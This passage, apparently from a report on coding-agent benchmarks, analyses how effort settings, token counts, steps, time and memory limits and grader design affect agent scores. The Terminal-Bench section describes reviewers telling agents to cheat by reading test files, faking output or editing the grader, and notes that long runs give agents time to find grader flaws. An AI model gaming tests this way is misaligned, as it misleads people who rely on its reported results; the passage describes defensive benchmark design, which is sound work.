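Token use and score are more closely related at the high setting, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The five models that use the most tokens also have the five highest scores. However, four of those five are Google's, so the correlation may largely reflect that Google's current models both use many tokens and code well. *CLASHarness* found the opposite relation among models operating a computer's screen, where those that reasoned more passed less often. Whether models that use more tokens score higher evidently depends on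 the models and tasks compared.

Giving models the same setting doesn't make them comparable, because they can still use very different numbers of tokens. At high, the average ranges from 16,000 tokens per task for GPT-5.6 Sol to 135,000 for Argon. Even within one product line, Anthropic warns that the levels of Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as those of Sonnet 5. On CursorBench 4.0, Sonnet 5 at high took 85 steps and scored 30.8%, while Sonnet 5.5 at high took 41 steps and scored 47.8%. Each model scored higher when it worked longer, but someone who compared only these two results might conclude that shorter runs are better.

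### More thinking is not the same as more steps

For most models, tokens and steps rise together, so it is impossible to tell which of them goes with the better score. Two of Google's models are an exception. At low, Carbon and Argon take more steps than at medium but write far less:

| Model and setting | Score | Steps | Tokens | Tokens per step | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, low | 55.0% | 127 | 48,526 | 382 | $8.64 |
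| Carbon, medium | 60.4% | 83 | 103,189 | 1,243 | $7.22 |
| Argon, low | 47.9% | 121 | 40,541 | 335 | $7.96 |
| Argon, medium | 55.8% | 101 | 128,231 | 1,270 | $7.64 |

Carbon takes 44 more steps at low than at medium but scores 5.4 points lower, so extra steps can't explain the higher score at medium. A plausible explanation is that an agent that thinks little before acting has to work by trial and error. It may open the wrong file or make an edit that breaks something, and each mistake adds several steps.

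The low setting also costs more than medium, at $8.64 against $7.22. The token counts must cover mainly what the model writes, since 382 tokens per step is too few to include the history, which the model rereads at each step. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Carbon's standard price as $20 per million output tokens. At that price, output accounts for about $1 of the cost at low and $2 at medium. Most of the rest is presumably the cost of rereading the history.

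Still, only two models show this pattern, and both are from the Gemini 4 family. Two others in that family, Neon and Hydrogen, take fewer steps at low than at medium. So did Argon on version 4.0, where it took 110 steps at low and 115 at medium. It also wrote 94,200 tokens per task at low on that version, more than twice as many as on version 4.1. Perhaps Google changed what low means, or Cursor changed its harness. A few runs that loop for hundreds of steps could also be raising the average while the typical run is short.

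Results from other tests support this reading. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-luna also took many more steps with reasoning off. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents search for working sequences of tool calls, more reasoning led to fewer failed searches. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium, including tokens spent on failures.

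*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at the number of turns in a run and how much the model writes in each turn. The study ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose reasoning can be read in full, at four settings from no reasoning to max. On customer-service tasks, the model wrote more in each turn at higher effort, but the number of turns barely changed. On SWE-bench Verified, it also took more turns.

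They also edited the reasoning directly, which no effort setting can do. At each turn, a second model marked the parts of Kimi K3's reasoning that were padding or repeated known information. The software deleted these parts, and Kimi K3 chose its action again from what was left. With 41% of its reasoning deleted, Kimi K3 solved 89.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 89.0% when nothing was deleted and 73.0% when all of it was. This is better evidence than the Gemini figures that thinking itself contributes to success. It also shows that a large part of the thinking contributes nothing, so a count of reasoning tokens overstates how much useful thinking the model did.

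### The averages hide the runs

Every figure in Cursor's table is an average over tasks. Readers can't tell from it whether the successful runs were longer or shorter than the failed ones. The following invented numbers show how much room this leaves:

| Setting | Successful runs | Failed runs | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 runs of 20 steps | 50 runs of 40 steps | 50% | 30 |
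| High | 60 runs of 40 steps | 40 runs of 100 steps | 60% | 64 |

In this example, the higher setting takes more steps and scores better, as in Cursor's table. But at both settings, the failed runs are at least twice as long as the successful ones. A user who sees a run pass 80 steps should expect it to fail, even though the high setting was the right choice.

The averages also don't show where the additional tokens go. Zeng and colleagues could trace this because they had the result of every task. Across their benchmarks, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at the low setting to 78.4% at high, but 69% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 27% to failures that became successes. From high to max, the success rate didn't measurably improve. Tasks whose outcome didn't change took 81% of the additional tokens, and failures that became successes took 12%.

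A rising average can also include losses like those Sun and colleagues saw. Fable's 2.5-point gain from extra high to max could mean that it solved another 2.5% of the tasks and lost none, or that it solved another 8% and failed 5.5% that it had solved at extra high.

The effort setting also changes more than how much the model thinks. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that it controls how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it goes before returning to the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for context than to use tokens working something out. This could matter a good deal on CursorBench, where prompts are often vague. If nobody answers the question, the run probably fails, whereas in ordinary use the engineer would reply and the work would continue. High effort may therefore help less when someone is there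 to answer than it does on the benchmark.

### Why the 2025 experiments looked different

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found so little benefit partly because it tested older models. According to Hallie, Anthropic trains its models to behave differently at each effort level and watches for overthinking during training because it makes them less effective. The leaderboard's 2025 experiments only switched the older Claude models' reasoning on or off.

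The two studies also differ in how the higher setting affected the total amount of work. It lowered the cost of the 2025 SWE-bench runs, so those agents may not have done more work overall. On CursorBench, it increased the number of tokens in all 41 cases and the cost in 39 of them.

The two tests also differ in how much chance affects their scores, and this difference is probably important. Sun and colleagues used only 44 tasks in their test on SWE-Bench Pro without the repository history. Excluding runs without reasoning, scores rose in 12 of the 20 steps from one effort level to the next, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. Sonnet 5's score fell from 56.8% at low effort to 50.0% at extra high, while on CursorBench 3.2 it rose from 47.7% to 58.7% between the same settings. But with 44 tasks and one run of each, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 10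 points if the runs are treated as independent. Sonnet 5's score on SWE-Bench Pro could therefore have fallen by chance even if more effort improves its performance. Cursor repeated its runs, which makes a steady rise easier to see.

Kimi K3's results also show why one benchmark is not enough:

| Test | Low | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 50.5% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro without the history (44 tasks) | 54.5% | 52.3% | 70.5% |
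| Terminal-Bench (89 tasks) | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |

CursorBench scores, like those reported by Zeng and colleagues, rise clearly up to the high setting and then rise little or not at all. The scores in the other two rows, from Sun and colleagues, go up and down, as one would expect from small samples, and real differences between the tasks may also contribute.

Some kinds of work seem to gain less from more thinking. Between high and extra high effort, Neon's score rises from 63.7% to 65.4% on CursorBench, but Artificial Analysis reports that it falls from 33.4% to 28.0% on GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents wrote programs that build statistical models. One agent, Codex, used 69,600 tokens at its lowest effort setting and 170,500 at its highest. Across the agents, higher token use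 was reliably associated with more code but not with better performance.

The harness also matters. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports from controlled experiments that extra effort can help on difficult tasks or add cost without benefit, and that a measure that saves work in one harness may not in another. Cursor adapts its harness to individual models, while the 2025 experiments often used a generalist one. Measuring how much each of these factors matters would require running the 2025 models on CursorBench, or today's models on the 2025 tasks with enough repetitions.

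### Training decides how long a model works

The length of a run also depends on what the model's developer rewarded. Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. In the Composer 2 report, Cursor describes a penalty for length that forms part of this reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

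Here C(x) is the penalty and x is the length of the run. Cursor calculates x as a weighted sum of the tokens for thinking, tool calls, tool output and the final message, plus the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With q = 0, the penalty equals x, so each unit of length adds the same amount to it. With a larger q, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

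For k = 1 and q = 2, values chosen only for illustration, the formula simplifies to x / (1 + x). A run of length 1 then has a penalty of 1/2, or 0.50, and a run of length 10 has a penalty of 10/11, or about 0.91, so a run ten times as long has less than twice the penalty.

The penalty affects behavior through how much it rises with each extra unit of work. Going from length 1 to length 2 raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 10 to 11 raises it by less than 0.01. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and a further check takes one unit of work and improves the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The check then raises the expected reward by 0.05. Training would discourage the check in a run of length 1, where it adds 0.17 to the penalty, but encourage it in a run of length 10, where it adds less than 0.01. Cursor's stated aim is a model that is quick on easy requests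 and thinks longer on hard ones.

A model trained this way will have short runs on easy tasks and long runs on hard ones by design. Since it also fails more often on hard tasks, its failures will tend to be longer, whether or not long runs do any harm. Cursor found that the penalty also led the model to make several tool calls in parallel, which reduces the number of turns without reducing the work.

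Sun and colleagues summarize the different methods other developers use. Kimi K3's training penalizes runs that exceed a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained its open model, Inkling, with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. Qwen3 uses an external limit that interrupts the model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues point out that no published method guarantees that a higher setting will do better on any given task.

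These choices may explain some of the differences in Cursor's table. At the high setting, GPT-5.6 Sol uses 16,000 tokens per task and scores 33.2%, while Haiku 5.5 uses 77,000 and scores 37.5%. Haiku may need more tokens to get a similar result, or Anthropic may have penalized it less for length during training. The second explanation is plausible because Haiku costs only $0.31 per task, compared with $3.00 for Sol.

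Cursor treats long runs as a sign of difficulty. In the later stages of Composer 2's training, it used the number of turns and thinking tokens to identify harder tasks, then gave the model more of those tasks.

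## Terminal-Bench: tokens, steps and the effect of time limits

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents use a command line to do technical tasks, such as repairing a payments system or completing a formal proof. Anyone can download the tasks and repeat a run, which isn't possible with CursorBench. In 2026 its maintainers twice loosened limits on time or computing resources because the limits were causing agents to fail tasks. On a similar benchmark with longer tasks, most failed runs ran out of time.

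### Testing the tasks before the agents

Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 tasks in seven domains. An agent may have to hand in source code, a database, a computer design for a machine part or a musical score.

As Terminal-Bench describes the process, a reviewer and a language model first judge each proposal. Once the contributor has built the task, it goes through automatic checks, trial runs by agents and two levels of human review. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the reviewers, explains what the trial runs are for:

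- The reference solution must score 1.0, and a run that does nothing must score 0.0. Otherwise the grader is faulty.
- Frontier agents attempt the task, and reviewers read the trajectories to see whether failures come from real difficulty or from unclear instructions. An unfair task gets the same zero as a hard one.
- An agent gets instructions to cheat, for instance by reading the test files, faking the output or editing the grader. If it succeeds, the author often has to rewrite the grader so that it checks the final result instead of the method.

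When a run ends, the software copies the agent's files into a second container that holds the grader, so the agent can't edit the tests. The maintainers can also regrade old runs after fixing a grader, without paying for new ones. Agents have full internet access but are told not to search for solutions to the task, an instruction the maintainers call surprisingly effective.

The reviewer later checked whether the hardest accepted tasks were solvable, and a small number weren't. One possible cause is too short a time limit. Running a finished solution takes much less time than working one out, so a task can pass the reference test and still give agents too little time.

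### Half the tokens, more steps, the same score

GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness passed 34.4% of runs on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 33.8%. Sol used about half as many tokens as Fable and cost about 40% less, but it took more steps. Of two weaker models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (21.1%) also used more tokens and fewer steps than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (20.8%). The difference therefore seems to come from how each company trains its models and builds its harness, and we can learn little from it about success.

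Neither token counts nor step counts alone can be used to compare effort across models. Steps vary in size, companies divide text into tokens differently, and only some token counts include the earlier history that is resent to the model.

This last difference probably explains why the order reversed on the next version of the benchmark. In the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Sol used 4.4 billion tokens in total and Fable 3.8 billion. With five runs for each of the 66 tasks, Sol averaged about 13 million tokens per run. The chart of output tokens for version 3.0 ends at 800,000, so the newer totals must include what the models read. An agent that takes many short steps writes little but rereads its history often. Sol may therefore have written fewer tokens than Fable but used more in total. The two versions may also have used different effort settings. In addition, the chart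 for 3.0 shows only about 270 runs each for Sol and Fable, compared with about 370 for the two weaker models.

The wider leaderboard shows how loosely tokens, cost and success are connected:

| Model | Score on version 4.0 | Total tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 8.0 billion | $4,700 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 19.4 billion | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
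| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 |
| Grok 4.5 | 12.4% | 3.4 billion | $2,100 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | 21.6 billion | $9,600 |

Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between tokens and score was −0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.1. On CursorBench at high effort, it was 0.81. Cost doesn't measure effort either, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used the same number of tokens, but one cost more than five times as much as the other.

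Running time does not always follow token use. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists results for an older version of the benchmark, on which every model used the same harness, Terminus 2. Of the top four models, Fable 5.1 used the fewest tokens, 257,000 per test, but took the longest, at 8 minutes 20 seconds. GPT-6 Astra used 292,000 tokens in 4 minutes 34 seconds. A time limit can therefore stop one agent but not another that does as much work, because the second runs on faster servers.

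### Longer limits in version 4.0

The release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Eight of those 28 tasks had allowed too little time or too few computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that the 28 repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost the same. About 29% of the tokens that agents had spent on failed runs of the repaired tasks had gone into work now confirmed as solvable in version 2.1. Someone who saw only the old results could have thought the agents were floundering during this work.

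Version 4.0, released in August 2026, gives every task an eight-hour limit and adjusts the memory and processors available. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, according to Terminal-Bench. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

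Fable 5 rose from 33.8% to 44.5% and Sol from 34.4% to 37.3%. Removing eight of the 74 tasks could have raised Fable's score to at most 33.8 × 74/66 = 37.9%, and only if it had never passed any of the eight. At least 6.6 points of its rise must come from something else, such as the longer limits, the repairs, a different effort setting or luck. Sol's whole rise could come from the removals, since 34.4 × 74/66 = 38.6%. Because everything changed at once, we can't tell from the scores how much the extra time helped.

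The maintainers don't treat the versions as comparable. They change the first part of the version number when developers have to repeat their runs, and the second part when regrading is enough. Version 4.1, for example, has the same tasks as 4.0 but updated graders. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Shaw (2026) asks developers to state the version next to any score. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* had Kimi K3.1 Pro first, with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

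### Partial credit for very long tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for 46 much longer tasks. In many, the agent must repair a deliberately broken program, such as one that finds flooded areas in satellite images. The tests the agent can see cover simple cases and contribute little to the score. Hidden tests generate harder cases, with missing values, renamed fields or rotated images.

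The grader divides each task into K subtasks and gives each a score r between 0 and 1. It then takes a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Suppose an agent completes three of five subtasks, half-finishes the fourth and fails the fifth, which is the final goal. With equal weights, the score is R = 3.5/5 = 0.70. If the final goal has a weight of 3, R = 3.5/7 = 0.50. The same work can therefore get different scores, depending on the weights the task's author chose. An attempt counts as a pass if R is at least 0.95.

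Of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05 and 491 fell in between. Kimi K2.6, for example, passed no tasks but scored at least 0.75 on five, which a pass/fail score would not show. Partial credit can reward useless work, though. As a remedy, Snorkel AI describes how Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, fails any attempt with missing or unreadable files before awarding points for quality.

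On a few tasks, success depends partly on how long the agent survives. In one, the agent plays chess against a superhuman program, and its score depends on how long it lasts. In another, it plays the video game Snake and has to stay alive as long as possible. Surviving longer takes more moves, so the scoring on these tasks will tend to favor longer runs.

### Most failed runs ended at the limit

The average run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench took 239 steps (which Li and colleagues call episodes), 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes. The time limit was 90 minutes, but one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes, and Li and colleagues don't explain how this was possible. The other 16 models averaged 83 minutes. These averages mostly reflect the limit, so they are poor estimates of how long the tasks would take without it.

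Li and colleagues report that 518 of 660 failed runs (79%) were still working when time ran out. But with 50 passes in 782 runs, there should be 732 failures. The missing 72 equal the combined failures of Grok 4.5 (33) and GPT-5.6 Sol (39). The breakdown therefore probably comes from an earlier version of the paper that didn't include these two models, and so doesn't cover the current leader.

This would also explain why reports name different leaders. In the version dated October 14, 2026, Grok 4.5 leads with 28.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 have 15.2% each. Without Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 leads. But on Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.5 scored 17.8%, about half of Sol's score. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, harnesses and time limits, and any of these differences could have reversed the order of Grok 4.5 and Sol.

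A time limit can create a link between length and failure where none existed. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 runs, and its chance of success is 60% however long the run takes:

| Natural length | Runs | Passes without a limit | Result with a 90-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 | 15 | 15 passes and 10 failures at 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 25 | 15 | 15 passes and 10 failures at 60 minutes |
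| 120 minutes | 25 | 15 | 25 failures at 90 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 25 | 15 | 25 failures at 90 minutes |

Without a limit, passes and failures both average 112.5 minutes. With the limit, the pass rate falls to 30%, and passes average 45 minutes while failures average 77 minutes ((20 × 45 + 50 × 90) / 70). This gap appears because the limit turned 30 slow successes into long failures, but a reader might take it to mean that long runs are a sign of trouble.

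The example assumes that every unfinished run fails. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, so an unfinished run can still earn credit. Unfinished runs earned an average reward of 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so most were far from complete. Some might have passed with several more hours and others were probably stuck, but we can't tell which from their scores at 90 minutes.

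### What researchers can do about cut-off runs

Researchers can report the pass rate at several limits. In the example, it would be 15% at 45 minutes, 30% at 90, 45% at 180 and 60% at 300. If the agent isn't told the limit, one set of long runs is enough to calculate all four rates. But agents in Terminal-Bench are told the limit, and an agent with 45 minutes may choose a quicker method than one with 300, so each limit needs its own runs.

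They can also report cut-off runs separately from other failures, as Li and colleagues do. In the example, 30 runs passed, 20 failed within the limit and 50 were cut off, so their outcome is unknown. The pass rate without a limit must then lie between 30% and 80%.

To narrow this range, researchers can let some of the unfinished runs continue and use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data with cut-off observations. Suppose they pick 10 of the 50 unfinished runs at random. Five end at 120 minutes and five at 240, with three passes in each group. At each time, the researchers multiply the estimated share of all runs still going by the fraction of observed runs that pass:

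- By 60 minutes, 30% of all runs have passed and 50% are still going.
- At 120 minutes, 3 of the 10 observed runs pass, which adds 0.50 × 3/10, or 15 points. Five of the 10 have ended, so an estimated 25% of all runs are still going.
- At 240 minutes, 3 of the remaining 5 pass, which adds 0.25 × 3/5, or another 15 points.

The total matches the true rate of 60%, even though 40 of the slow runs stopped at 90 minutes. Plotting the total against time shows the success rate at every time limit. In practice, an estimate from ten runs would be very noisy, and it would be too high if the researchers continued only the runs that looked promising.

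More time wouldn't help agents that stop too early. Li and colleagues count 124 failed runs in which the agent chose to stop, including 14 that had scored at least 0.75. On one legal task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87. Li and colleagues see this as overconfidence, but the similar scores may also mean that the hidden grader requires something the instructions don't make clear.

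### Where runs fail on LongCLI-Bench

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from research and engineering. The team tried out the tasks with Codex, dropped those that were too easy or too hard to grade consistently, and kept 20. This selection may put the models that run in Codex at a disadvantage. The average task has 104 files and would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes. The nine agents averaged between 9 and 30 minutes per run, and none had a pass rate above 16.7%.

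A step score is the percentage of a task's requirements that the agent met. For seven of the nine agents, more than half of the runs that missed some requirement scored below 30%. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail early, because later parts of a task depend on earlier ones. But the score is based on which tests passed, so it doesn't show when the agent went wrong. An agent that wrote code for every part could also score near zero if a late mistake stopped the program from starting.

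A second step score checks whether features that worked before the agent began still work. Because it gives partial credit, a high average can hide damage. All nine agents averaged above 98%, yet between 12% and 30% of their runs broke something. An agent that changed nothing would score 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing features least often, probably because it got so little done.

Feng and colleagues also gave two of the agents different kinds of help. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

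| Help given | Pass rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 17.6 minutes |
| Test results from earlier attempts | 55.0% | 43.8 minutes |
| A plan written by a person, without code | 58.3% | 15.4 minutes |

The two kinds of help raised the pass rate by about the same amount, but one more than doubled the time and the other slightly reduced it. Both gave the agent information it had lacked, either about what the tests required or about how to approach the task. In the second row, the agent took longer because it used that information in further attempts, so the result doesn't show that an unaided agent would do better by working longer.

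Feng and colleagues read 50 failed trajectories and often found agents making a superficial change, rerunning the same command and getting the same error until they reached the step limit. A higher limit would probably have lengthened these runs without making them succeed.

### Memory limits can make failures shorter

Each container also has a limit on memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. At the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded the resources specified for its task, even briefly.

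| Resource limit | Runs with infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As specified for the task | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Giving agents up to three times the specified resources prevented crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. With more than three times the specified resources, agents could use methods that had been impossible before. For example, in a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing large data-science packages. If there is little memory, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other agents implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory.

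If a machine runs out of memory during installation, the run fails very early, so tight memory limits can make failures look shorter. Tight time limits have the opposite effect. The same agent could show either pattern on the same tasks, depending on how the tester set up the machines.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure this. They suspect that models respond more slowly when the servers are busy, which would leave an agent with fewer steps before the time limit.

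Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of differences below three points unless the testers used the same documented setup. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score could also vary by several points between runs by chance. Anthropic also recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of memory for each container, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down. The gap between them should be large enough to prevent needless crashes but too small to raise scores noticeably.

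Terminal-Bench's maintainers used this method to set the limits for version 4.0. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on the benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview's 82% on version 2.0 also comes from a test with two resource levels, the specified amount and three times that amount. But that test kept the original time limits, so a run that would have succeeded with more time could still count as a failure.

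## SWE-Marathon, FrontierSWE and EdgeBench: tasks that run for many hours

SWE-Marathon, FrontierSWE and EdgeBench give agents jobs such as writing a compiler or training a weather model, with time limits of up to 20 hours. EdgeBench also records the score throughout each run, which shows when the agent made progress. But a longer run gives an agent more time to find flaws in the grader.

### A C compiler that passed 778 of 780 tests

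Desai, Hu and colleagues describe 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon*. Eight involve rebuilding or extending existing software, five require building a working copy of a product such as Slack, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimization problems. Each task has a time limit of between 2 and 10 hours, which the agents don't know.

In one task, the agent must write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, from scratch in the language Rust. It may use the existing compiler gcc only to turn the finished instructions into a file that runs. The agent gets more than 780 test programs to check its work. The grader adds hidden ones, for about 900 in total, and fails the run if any program behaves differently than it does when compiled by gcc.

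Near the end of one run, Claude Opus 4.7's compiler passed 778 of the 780 visible tests. The model submitted it as final and scored zero. With partial credit, the same work might have scored more than 99%.

For some of the product copies, a second agent also checks that a person could use the program. It opens the program in a browser and tries to sign up, create a channel or post a message. The run receives the lower of this agent's score and the score from tests of the program's inner workings. One copy of Slack passed all of those tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window.

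Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. In a talk on *SWE-Marathon*, Desai said that the best one, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 26%, and that GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 12%. Both models date from the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

### Making a fast program faster

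The second version of FrontierSWE, made by the company Proximal, came out in September 2026 and has 34 tasks. They include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig and decoding speech from recordings of brain activity. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, each run can take up to 20 hours and gets a score from 0 to 100%. A model's main score is the average of five runs per task, and the leaderboard also lists the best and worst of the five. All models run at maximum reasoning effort in the same harness, so differences between harnesses don't affect the ranking.

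Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* describes a task the company helped design for the benchmark's original version. The agent has to speed up one layer of Granite, an IBM language model. The layer first processes the user's prompt all at once, then produces the answer token by token. Prime Intellect chose a model that engineers had already optimized, so the obvious improvements had been made.

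Before measuring speed, the grader checks that the new version's results match a trusted version's on hidden inputs, both at several points inside the layer and at the end. Most agents understood the layer, but many sped up only the token-by-token part or changed the results too much. Only two runs, one by Codex and one by Gemini, came close to the speed of a hidden optimized version. None of the final solutions used the lowest-level programming tools for the graphics chip, which Prime Intellect thinks could bring further gains.

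Agents worked on the original tasks for 11 hours on average and solved almost none of them. Claude Fable 5 later took first place on FrontierSWE. It worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks and reached the top score on some.

### Does a task need long work, or only allow it?

A 20-hour limit shows only how long an agent may work, and the number of tokens used is not much better evidence that a task needs long work. SWE-Marathon's runs have a median of 7.6 million tokens, but a few very large runs (the largest used 877 million) raise the average to 27.2 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier history sent to them again.

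The number of tokens used depends heavily on the harness. On the same 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in the Terminus 2 harness and 4.8 million in Codex. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run, and in one run the agent made the same call 877 times in a row.

Estimates of human working time don't depend on the harness. The people who proposed SWE-Marathon's tasks estimated that each would take a human between 40 and 400 hours. But an agent that has seen similar software in training may need far less work than an expert who has to design it.

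SWE-Marathon's reviewers, like those of Terminal-Bench, also have leading agents try each task, usually three times. This removes tasks that agents can finish easily, but a task that remains may be hard because it needs one unusual idea rather than many hours of work.

Successful runs are better evidence of how much work a task needs, because a task can't need more work than the shortest run that solved it. One SWE-Marathon task is to move a robot-control model from one machine-learning library to another. Failing runs used a median of 9.0 million tokens, but passing runs used a median of 2.2 million, so this task doesn't need 27 million. On another task, which compares networks of proteins, passing runs used a median of 18.5 million tokens and failing runs 19.5 million. That task does seem to need a long run, at least from these agents.

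### What 20 tasks can tell us

With only 20 tasks, a score is very uncertain. Suppose an agent solves 6 of them, or 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 10% to 50%. This simple method is unreliable for small samples. The Wilson interval, which works better, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3, n = 20 and z = 1.96, this becomes (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or 14.5% to 51.9%. An agent that solved 10 of the 20 tasks would have an interval from 30% to 70%, which overlaps widely with the first. The benchmark would need about 320 tasks to narrow the interval to roughly five points on either side of 30%. One full round of testing on SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks already costs tens of thousands of dollars.

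Running each task five times reduces the uncertainty in the score less than it seems to. Desai and colleagues base their error bars on the number of runs, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points for a score of 30% on 100 runs. That is reasonable for estimating how the agent does on these particular 20 tasks. But if an agent always solves 6 of them and never solves the other 14, the 80 runs after the first attempt at each task add no information about how it would do on a different set of similar tasks. The standard error for that estimate could be as high as 10.2 points.

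Comparisons between two agents can be more precise than these intervals suggest, because both attempt the same tasks. If one agent solves every task the other solves and three more, its lead doesn't come from getting easier tasks. Even so, each task accounts for 5 points of the total on SWE-Marathon, up to 2.9 on FrontierSWE and up to 0.7 on EdgeBench. A single faulty grader on SWE-Marathon could therefore reverse the order of two agents a few points apart.

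### EdgeBench follows the score hour by hour

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) tracks the score within each run, whereas the studies of SWE-bench Verified compared runs that had ended at different times. Its 134 tasks cover software, science, optimization, professional work, mathematical proofs and games, and experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task. The agent works for 12 hours, and the software restarts it if it stops early or crashes. The agent can submit its work to a judge at any time and gets back a score or other comments. At fixed intervals, the software also scores a copy of the work without showing the agent the result.

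In one task, the agent is given data from two detectors and has to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, which came from two merging black holes. The judge compares five parts of the agent's analysis with the published one: the shape of the signal at each detector (15% of the score each), a chart of its frequencies at each detector (20% each), and the speed and separation of the black holes (30%).

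GPT-5.5 submitted work 224 times during one run, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of those submissions raised it by at least 0.1 points. After several hours, the judge's scores for each part showed that the largest gap was in the black holes' motion. The agent then focused on calibrating their masses and raised that part's score from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour, worth 7.4 points of the total. Later it raised the score for one detector's signal from about 47 to 95, worth another 7.2 points.

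Scores on single tasks often stay level for hours and then jump, but the average over all 134 tasks rises smoothly. Zhu and colleagues describe it with this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score reached by time t, S_max is the level the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that level. The exponent β sets how steep the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the round values S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.8 hours and β = 1 (chosen here for illustration, not taken from the paper) come very close to the published scores:

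| Hours | Published score | Score from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

Opus 4.8 had 76% of its final score after the first two hours and gained 0.4 points in the last two hours. With these values, another 12 hours would add about 1.6 points. EdgeBench's tasks leave room for improvement throughout the 12 hours, but most of the improvement comes early.

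### A very close fit, and what it proves

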